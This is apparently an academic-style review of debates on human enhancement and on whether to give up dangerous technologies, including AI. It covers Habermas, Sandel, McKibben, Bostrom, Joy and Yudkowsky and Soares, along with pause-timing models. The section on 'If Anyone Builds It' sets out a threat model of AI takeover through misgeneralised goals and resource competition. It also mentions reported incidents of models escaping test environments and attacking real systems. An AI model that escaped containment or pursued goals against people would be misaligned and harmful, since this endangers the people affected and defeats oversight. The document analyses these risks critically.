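Some critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine a person's life. He explicitly denies this, since knowing they had a designer could trouble someone even if the design had little effect. Wienmeister (2022) also defends him in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, arguing that the critics misread his case as one about empirical conditions and about means and ends.

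Habermas admits that a designed person might respond "so what?" No one has yet grown up with an enhanced memory, so we can't ask how such a person would react. His argument has another problem, which he partly recognises. Once parents can choose enhancement, a child can also blame them for declining it. Refusing would not free one family from this blame, and only a general ban could come close to doing so. His argument therefore gives lawmakers more reason to ban enhancement than it gives any single couple to refuse it.

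### Talents as gifts

Sandel agrees with Habermas that designing children is wrong, but he thinks explanations like Habermas's, which appeal to the child's freedom, fail. A child who isn't designed doesn't choose her genes either, because they come from chance. The child's freedom also doesn't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

Sandel objects to the wish for mastery, which he calls "hyperagency". Parents who can't choose their children's traits learn to accept what they did not ask for, which the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thinks that people who lost this attitude would become less humble and would blame each other for more things. A basketball coach who now criticises a player for standing in the wrong place might one day criticise him for being short. Sandel also thinks people would feel less solidarity. He argues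 that successful people owe something to others because their talents are largely good luck, and that if talents became achievements, they could conclude that they owed nothing.

Sandel's argument assumes that people now see their talents as gifts and would stop doing so if they could choose them. The second assumption is doubtful for children. A girl whose parents paid to improve her memory did nothing to earn it, so she is just as lucky as a girl born with the same memory, and owes others just as much. The assumption is more plausible for adults who enhance themselves, since they might well take credit for the result.

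Defenders of enhancement also ask how it differs from tennis camp and private tutors. Sandel replies that the resemblance counts against the tutoring, because pushy parents show the same desire for control. This is consistent, but it makes his objection a matter of degree. Parents who pay for piano lessons without being controlling could presumably edit an embryo in the same spirit. Sandel also has to distinguish treatment from enhancement, because illness is unbidden too and his objection would otherwise apply to medicine. He says that healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish, but the growth hormone case shows that those capacities can be hard to identify.

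### "Enough"

In his 2003 book *Enough*, McKibben warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) each threaten to take people past "a point of no return". He thinks people in rich countries already live long enough, own enough and have "Enough intelligence. Enough capability", a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?* He would keep antibiotics and computers, and he accepts gene therapy if patients do not pass the genetic changes on to their children. He argues that curing the sick and feeding the hungry do not require anyone to become more than human.

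Bill McKibben's main premise in *Enough* is that human lives get their meaning from limits, above all death. The book opens with a marathon he ran, and he argues that a runner whose parents had bought her better lungs could not be sure that a good time was her own achievement. A child engineered to love music might likewise wonder whether the love was hers. McKibben also expects an arms race in which parents have to buy each improvement because other parents have, and an older sister is outdated once a younger child gets newer improvements.

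Gessert objects that McKibben assumes a fixed, true self, which he considers a cultural construct. Buddhist civilisations have flourished without that idea, and he sees no reason why engineered people would find life less surprising. It is also unclear why present human limits should be the ones that matter. A runner with better lungs would still get tired and still have rivals. Americans gained about thirty years of life expectancy in the twentieth century, and few would say their lives lost meaning as a result.

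In The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, a reviewer recalls asking McKibben whether it might be worth re-engineering a species that slaughters its own members. McKibben answered that people remain "a sweet, interesting, intriguing species" and can improve within their biological limits. His hope is attractive but does not show that those limits are the right ones.

McKibben links enhancement to intelligent machines mainly because both could replace human beings. He partly follows Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had published his argument about the dangers of new technology three years earlier. Engineered people might become a different species, while machines might surpass the human brain and replace humanity. He sees a similar contempt for human life behind both projects, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an android that wants to be human to a human who wants to be an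 ape. He also thinks an engineered person would be something like a robot. The Monitor's reviewer found the chapters on machines less convincing than those on genes.

### Would less be better?

All five critics want to protect human beings roughly as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for what already exists. They cite a survey that offered six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

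The reversal test checks for this bias. Suppose a safe treatment would raise average intelligence from 100 to 105 on today's IQ scale.

1. A critic says that an average of 105 would make society worse, because people would get bored sooner and invent deadlier weapons.
2. Someone asks her whether an average of 95 would make it better. She will almost certainly say no.
3. She now believes that 100 is better than both 95 and 105. Counting in fives from 60 to 140 there are 17 possible averages, and she has settled on the one that people happen to have. If one of them is best and nobody knows which, the chance that it is 100 is about 6%.
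4. She therefore owes a reason for thinking that 100 is special. If she has none, she probably prefers it because she is used to it.

The test does not prove that 105 is better, and it works best for small changes, but it can still be embarrassing for critics. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, worried in a 2003 report that much longer lives might be worth less. It then said it would not want shorter lives either and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there.

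A critic might answer that evolution has already found the best level for each trait, which is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But large brains had greater drawbacks when food was scarcer and birth more dangerous than they are today. Evolution also favours traits that help people have descendants, and those traits don't necessarily help them live well.

A critic might object instead to the disruption that enhancement would cause. Bostrom and Ord accept this objection for height, because if everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and buildings for no obvious benefit. But they think the disruption from higher intelligence, such as new school curricula, would be small and temporary, while the gains would be lasting.

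To show this, they add a second test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to lower the average from 100 to 95, but a permanent gene therapy can add five points and keep it at 100. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison disappears and the average begins to rise to 105. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. They conclude that 105 must be better than 100, even counting all the drawbacks of adjusting, and that the therapy would have been worth using without the poison.

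This argument is strong against people who predict that higher intelligence would have bad results, but much weaker against those who object to the means of raising it. They can reply that the therapy was a treatment when people first used it, and that poisoning the water is wrong whatever the average level of intelligence.

Some critics also object to enhancement because its effects are uncertain. In 2000, Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, called for an absolute ban on germline engineering, according to The Nation. He wasn't sure that it should be forbidden forever, but he wanted society to have to repeal a ban before anyone could do it. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unknown benefits may be as large as the unknown harms. That doesn't fully answer Lander, because a society can lift a ban later but may be unable to undo a change that children have inherited.

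The most interesting conservative reply draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. A mother, for example, would not exchange her son for a cleverer boy. Someone who feels this way about humanity can reject both 95 and 105 without believing that 100 is ideal. But this kind of attachment is a reason to protect people who already exist, and editing an embryo to improve its memory takes nothing away from them. It also gives no reason to keep parts of human nature that nobody values, such as the tendency to develop dementia. Clarke (2016) also argues that opponents can meet the test's burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

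Sandel has a simpler answer to Bostrom and Ord's test. He thinks parents already exert too much control over their children and would like them to exert less, so he doesn't treat the present amount as ideal. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass.

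## Should a dangerous technology be given up?

Sandel and Habermas would object to an embryo edit even if it worked perfectly. Prudential critics worry instead that a technology might do more damage than any benefit could make up for. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, made an early, partly joking version of this argument about machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He observed that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and argued that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them, but he still called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that if anyone thought this impossible,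 it only proved that people were already slaves.

That last step does not follow, because people could not give up farming either, and that doesn't mean wheat rules them. Butler expanded the letter in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has destroyed its more advanced machines. A passage in the novel gives a more precise reason for fear: none of the existing machines is a threat, but machines are changing with "extraordinary rapidity". This should not be read as Butler's programme, since he hinted in a preface that the chapters on machines were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name. But later writers have seriously worried about the speed of change.

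### Bill Joy's essay

McKibben partly followed the argument of Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

1. Engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one such thing could become many.
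2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants. The new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so one person or a small group could cause mass destruction.
3. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and nobody makes a profit by publicising the dangers.
4. Defences would come too late or be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.
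5. The only realistic course is therefore "relinquishment", which means limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy also thought the history of the atomic bomb showed how hard it is to stop developing a dangerous technology. The physicists at Los Alamos started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some felt that perhaps they should stop, but their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing. Joy thinks the most likely reason they continued was momentum, since the first test was close. They went ahead with the test although they had once worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk that a later calculation put at three in a million. The example is a little weaker than Joy suggests, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

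He took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. But he admitted that checking on companies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, and scientists brave enough to report wrongdoing.

Joy also used an argument from a repellent source. In a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he read a passage describing two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite stays in control and has no need of everyone else. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One of them gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls Kaczynski's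 actions murderous and "criminally insane", but says he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He was right to judge the two separately, because an idea is no more or less likely to be true when a murderer repeats it. Butler had described much the same drift into dependence in 1863.

### Three replies to Joy

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears, and had helped to cause them, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers might agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment, or might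 design machines that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central computer. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Defences had evolved against them, and he estimated their damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks.

Max More, a philosopher who headed a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, was harsher. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical and military advantages. He therefore considered a voluntary ban a utopian fantasy and a compulsory one a "frightening dystopia". If only responsible countries held back, he argued, they would disarm themselves. He also thought relinquishment immoral, because it would let people die of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He did not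 accept that better odds of survival would justify it, because he did not think survival mattered more than knowledge and progress.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubted that anyone could make the judgements Joy wanted. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he pointed out that the US defence department paid for an early computer network to avoid buying its contractors expensive machines, and that radar was developed for war before it guided airliners. He argued that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge a technology before it exists. He advised waiting for evidence of danger and being ready to stop when the danger was imminent.

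In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil argued that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see that it would be dangerous for every college laboratory to be able to make a new plague. Dertouzos argued that the ratio of good uses to evil ones stays about the same because the ratio of good people to evil people does. Even if that is true, a stable ratio is not reassuring when one evil person can kill millions.

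### What has happened since

On nanotechnology, Dertouzos was right to wait. Joy thought a breakthrough to machines that assemble almost anything atom by atom was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built such a machine. A ban in 2000 would have stopped useful research to prevent something that still isn't possible.

Joy's forecast about AI has turned out to be more accurate than Dertouzos's. Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, while Dertouzos saw no technology on the horizon that would lead to intelligent machines. OpenAI's agents now do some of the company's research. Dertouzos's error also exposes a weakness in his advice, since people who wait for proof that a danger is real may get it when companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars and no longer want to stop.

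In biology, nobody is known to have deliberately released an engineered plague. In 2023, regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related disorder. Kurzweil and More were right that patients would have lost a great deal if the whole field had been given up. The absence of a plague is less reassuring, because the skills and equipment needed to make one keep getting cheaper to acquire.

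Joy's biggest mistake was to underestimate what the makers of dangerous technology would need. Frontier AI takes far more than knowledge, and no terrorist group could hide a data centre like the one at New Carlisle. Correcting this mistake strengthens his conclusion, because inspectors can find large buildings more easily than ideas. It also weakens the claim that a ban would simply drive the work underground. The advantage may not last, though, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it.

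More's choice between utopia and dystopia leaves out ordinary law, and he was wrong to treat all compulsion as tyranny. Governments already forbid private companies to enrich uranium without permission, and most people do not feel oppressed by this. This does not show that rival governments could agree on something similar for AI.

### "If anyone builds it"

The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for giving up the attempt to build superintelligence. Soares spent about a decade trying to find ways to make AI keep to human intentions. The Swiss news site Watson summarises most of the reasoning in *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*.

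1. Companies grow AI systems more than they build them, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers inside a model what it is aiming at.
2. Training selects for behaviour, so the goals that come with it may lead to different behaviour in new conditions. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, and people then invented contraception.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and for a system that nobody switches off.
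4. A system far more capable than people would compete with them for resources and win, even if it had nothing against them.
5. Scientists normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it.

The argument applies even if AI improves gradually rather than suddenly improving itself. Its weakest step is the second, which shows that an AI's goals could differ from the ones its makers wanted, but not that they would differ enough for the AI to kill everyone. People use contraception, for example, but most still want children and love them.

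Soares doesn't claim to be certain. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compared the book's title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but sensible passengers would stop it before arguing about the odds. He thinks present systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He sees a warning in recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked real computer systems. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, says there is "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, but he can hardly know that about a kind of system no one has built.

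Yudkowsky and Soares are unusual among opponents of a technology because they think governments restrict most technologies too much. They write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. They also blame regulation for expensive housing and for the decline of American nuclear power. They would let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and would permit some medical AI under supervision. People who want faster progress could build reactors or do more research in biology.

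It would be difficult to keep the ban this narrow. A company can use the same chips to look for drugs and to train a more general system, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the uses a ban could permit would depend on what inspectors could check. They also do not seem to want the ban to be permanent. Bostrom notes that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of people genetically engineered for high intelligence. McKibben would object to that plan as well.

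### What people can learn by waiting

Stopping a bus delays the passengers by a few minutes, but stopping a technology may mean giving up much more, so the odds of harm matter. Those odds also change as people learn. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, presents a mathematical model of this problem with five main parts.

- The date is *t*, and the level of the technology, meaning how far a company has developed or spread it, is *l*. The level can rise but never fall, because the technology is irreversible.
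- The truth about the technology is θ. It is 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is dangerous, and at first nobody knows which.
- Society's benefit in each period is *v*(θ, *l*). It is zero when *l* is zero. It rises with *l* if the technology is good and falls with *l* if it is dangerous.
- The company's benefit is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing, convex function. In practice this means that the company captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does.
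- A benefit one period later counts for β times as much as the same benefit now, where β is less than 1.

A larger system may reveal side effects that weren't visible in a smaller one, while others appear only with time, whatever the system's size.

A small example shows why waiting can be worth more than it seems. Suppose there are two periods and a 60% chance that the technology is good. At full scale, it brings society 10 units of benefit per period if it is good and does 12 units of harm if it is dangerous. The expected net benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units per period, so someone who could decide only once would build it. Let β be 0.9, and suppose a quarter-scale version brings a quarter of the benefit or harm.

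| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in full at once | 1.2 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 2.28 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if good | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Build a quarter, learn the truth, expand only if good | 0.3 | 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3) = 4.32 | 4.62 |

Waiting gives up the average benefit of the first period, which is 1.2. The option value, or the value of being able to say no later, is 4.32, the difference between waiting with and without learning. If people might not learn the truth during the wait, waiting is still better than building at once as long as the chance of learning it is above 1.2 ÷ 4.32, or about 28%.

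The fourth plan is best if people can learn only by building the technology, which is the usual argument for careful experiment. It would not satisfy Soares, who thinks that a weak system can't show whether a much stronger one would be safe, and that if the first test of a strong one fails, there may be no chance to try again.

A company might build at once even though society would gain more from waiting. Suppose the company receives the full gain of 10 but bears only 3 of the loss of 12, because other people suffer the rest. Building at once is then worth (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3) × 1.9 = 9.12 to the company, compared with 5.40 for waiting.

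Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit" for such companies. At each date the regulator uses what it has learned so far to set the highest permitted level, and the company may choose any level up to that. Their first theorem is that this gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns and whichever preferences of this kind it has. The proof relies on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. If the company stays below the limit, it has probably seen something worrying, and society would want it to hold back too. Their second theorem, for a technology with a finite number of levels, is that this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep as events unfolded.

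The theorems do not specify how fast AI should advance. They also leave out rival companies, and assume that the regulator can measure the level and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think that a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking.

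Economists who study investment have long known that a firm should usually want more than a positive average return before making a commitment it can't undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, draws on earlier research to caution that delay preserves an option only if someone will be able to use it later. If a government waits five years and by then no politician dares to refuse the technology, it has accepted the drawbacks of delay without gaining anything.

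### What delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case against waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to heart surgery that may kill the patient, who will die anyway if the operation is put off for too long.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if AI added only 20 years. The calculation also compares only averages, and few people would swap 40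 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400.

In Bostrom's later calculations, safety research reduces the risk over time, and the best delay is then usually less than ten years. The delay is longest when research makes AI safer at an intermediate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and almost no progress makes waiting mostly pointless. In many cases he favors companies moving quickly until they have a very capable system, then pausing briefly before releasing it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

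All of this counts only the interests of people now alive. In 2003 Bostrom showed that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the new paper, also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

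The deaths during a delay are still a serious harm. At 170,000 a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them from its first day, the delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it should therefore wait, since that is a reduction of 2 points. If she thought the risk was 1%, removing a tenth of it would be a reduction of only 0.1 points, and she should not wait unless she also counts future generations.

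Delay also costs money. If AI would raise everyone's income by 10%, a five-year delay would cost each person half a year's income. That is a great deal to a poor family, but rich people benefit less from extra income and have more to lose by dying. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found that this greatly affects how much risk is worth taking for growth. According to Bostrom's summary, people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives.

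Whether a delay saves anyone depends on what safety researchers achieve in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for an imaginary company, using guesses from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a regulator limits the risk in any month to about 1% and the delay to a year, safety research has to make the most advanced system 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing power. The company has 30 months in total, so it can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters think. In one plan that meets both, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the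 value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these numbers are mainly an illustration of how much the outcome depends on it.

Critics of a pause also warn that it would end in a sudden jump. Chip factories would keep running during the pause, so companies could restart with far more computing power. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples each year, and four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. By his equations, a company that paused for a year and then put the usual half of its computing power into research would finish the 18-month stretch in about 11 months. The pause would delay the final system by only about five months, and the most dangerous stage would go by faster than without a pause.

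The jump isn't inevitable, because a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. A long pause might also discourage investors from paying for so many chips. But a regulator who wants the pause to delay AI by a full year would also have to limit the pace afterward.

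## Is technological progress unstoppable?

Many people think no one could enforce a one-year delay in AI development, because technology develops by its own logic or under pressures that people's choices cannot overcome. Scholars call this view technological determinism. Its supporters make at least five different arguments, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

### Arguments for inevitability

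Ellul made the most sweeping argument, that technique (his word for the most efficient method available) grows by itself because each new method causes problems that only another method can solve. A city with cars needs traffic lights, then engineers to time them, then software to help the engineers. People make each of these decisions, but Ellul thought they had no real alternative.

Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the reaction to such theories in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. Later scholars looked closely at how particular inventions came about, found people with rival ideas and interests, and concluded that even the bicycle could have turned out differently. Dafoe accepts much of this but thinks they were wrong to stop asking about larger patterns, such as the steady increase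 in the number of transistors on a chip. Even if Ellul is right, his argument doesn't establish how long each step takes, and a city can have cars for decades before it buys the software.

The argument from simultaneous invention has better evidence. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Ten years later Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) conclude from such cases that humanity will make much the same inventions in much the same sequence, whatever anyone decides. The three run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work. Kelly (2010) had similarly concluded that technologies would be inevitable if rerunning history produced the same ones each time.

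These coincidences show that one inventor's refusal rarely matters when others are working on the same problem. If Bell had given up the telephone on principle, Gray would have had the patent. But a list of simultaneous inventions can't include anything that nobody invented, and some simple inventions took a very long time. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that carries the thread across the loom faster, appeared in 1733. Barnett and his colleagues cite the wheel as something that separate civilisations all developed. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them, but that would not explain why nobody there made a wheelbarrow.

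In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version, the "technological completion conjecture", which is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that better instruments and broader knowledge eventually make even a neglected line of research so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false, for example if people could develop some technology but never do. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone will use a capability once they have it.

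Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, so a thousand-year ban would not refute it. His reason for it matters more to opponents of AI than the conjecture itself, because it suggests that a ban could work for decades and still get harder to enforce every year, as the computing power needed to train a dangerous system falls.

### Competition

Dafoe's own argument explains why people might adopt a technology that most of them would prefer to do without.

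1. A new technology makes something possible, and most groups are free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it and becomes richer or stronger in war.
3. The other groups have to copy it or lose wealth and territory to the first.
4. In the end nearly everyone who still has any power uses the technology, whatever they originally wanted.

An older generation of historians said that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In the classic example, Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, one of the longest delays in Maas's article. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years a new government was importing Western weapons and industry as fast as it could.

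This has some statistical support too. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others, and do so faster when the international system is more competitive. But if rivalry speeds up adoption, less rivalry should mean slower adoption. Dafoe's argument also allows for any delay that ends before a stronger rival appears, and in Japan's case that took a very long time.

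The pressure is weaker when the advantage is slow to arrive. Barnett and his colleagues accept that the world has held back from human cloning, but they point out that a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. They think restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons. Drago objects that nobody could disprove this claim, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up must not have been decisive. That objection is fair unless the defenders say in advance which technologies are decisive, which would make their claim a testable prediction. Advanced AI is an obvious test case. Barnett and his colleagues concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or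 regulate its use.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* from the history of general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the whole economy, such as electricity and printing. As Harrison recounts in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Suleyman describes how the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and how imperial China refused British manufactures, then writes that "none of it worked". Jewish printers were in fact working in Istanbul by 1493, and the later date applies to printing in Turkish. But by Suleyman's own account, the empire held out for more than 250 years. Even a tenth of that, about 25 years, would be welcome to someone who hopes to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

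### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

Grace disputes the assumption that economic incentives are overwhelming. People never build most of the machines they could, usually because the machines would be worthless. She thinks an AI that would probably kill its makers is one of these worthless machines. Competition favors technologies that help their users, so it gives people no reason to build one that would destroy them. This argument is correct but incomplete, because companies and governments may disagree about whether a system is dangerous, and those most confident that it is safe will be the most likely to build it.

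Grace also lists valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and much medical research. No treaty on cloning people or editing their genes covers every country, but countries have mostly avoided both, even though Grace thinks doing either would make a country more competitive. She argues that people who consider restraint hopeless treat every economic pressure as if it were infinitely strong.

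Her list mixes technologies that hardly anyone uses with ones that were held back only in some places. France banned fracking in 2011, for example, while American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest producer of natural gas. The ban shows that a rich country can turn down a profitable technology, but it did little to stop the technology from developing.

Maas gives a longer and stranger list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Electric cars were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, until buyers came to think of petrol cars as more masculine. A Soviet committee rejected a plan for an early version of the internet. Governments also abandoned work on nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains.

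Maas suspects that there are many more cases. Rejected proposals are harder to find than weapons that were used, since they may survive only in a footnote or a closed archive. When historians do find one, he thinks, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. This is a sensible warning, but admirers of a rejected technology can also wrongly believe that it would have worked, because nobody built it and discovered its flaws.

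### Two attempts at systematic evidence

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, tried to study restraint more systematically. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looked for cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to other people or ethical concerns. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose a promising one to investigate. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

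Some technologies have not been pursued despite their very large potential benefits. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It puts the total cost of not running early challenge trials for covid vaccines at a similar amount, plus 100,000 to a million deaths. Its estimate for nuclear power is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

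AI Impacts' project summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives several reasons why people held back. Social norms can be powerful when regulations support them, because a company that broke the rules would be fined and lose its reputation. Scientists have a lot of influence while a field is young. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have good reason to refuse. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, since engineers usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them.

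The summary's author admits to writing more confidently than the evidence warrants, and thinks the biggest doubt is whether anybody was really tempted. Society would have gained enormously from an earlier covid vaccine, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. Most of the estimated benefit of geoengineering lies in the future, so a government that hasn't cooled the planet in 2026 has not yet turned down the trillions it might gain in 2050. Nuclear power is therefore the best of the three examples, although its estimated value is by far the smallest. AI companies and their investors expect to collect much of the value themselves, so they are more strongly tempted than anyone in these studies.

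Harrison asked whether protest had made a difference. He chose cases where protesters or campaign groups might have had some influence, and which resembled AI in who was developing the technology, why they wanted it and why others feared it. He spent two to five hours on each, then estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of the outcome. For example, if Germany had a 50% chance of closing its nuclear plants without protests and a 70% chance with them, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

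His highest estimates are 40 to 70 points for stronger British climate targets in 2019, and 30 to 60 for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering test. In other cases he also names causes that had little to do with the protesters.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points | Another cause that Harrison mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's halt on approving modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 | Public alarm over mad cow disease |
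| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 | The Fukushima disaster |
| Cancellation of a British geoengineering test | 10–30 | A conflict of interest over a patent |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 | American money and technical help |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 | Cost, and doubts about their military value |
| Stricter international rules from 1990 on gases that damage the ozone layer | 1–10 | Manufacturers' hopes of selling substitutes |

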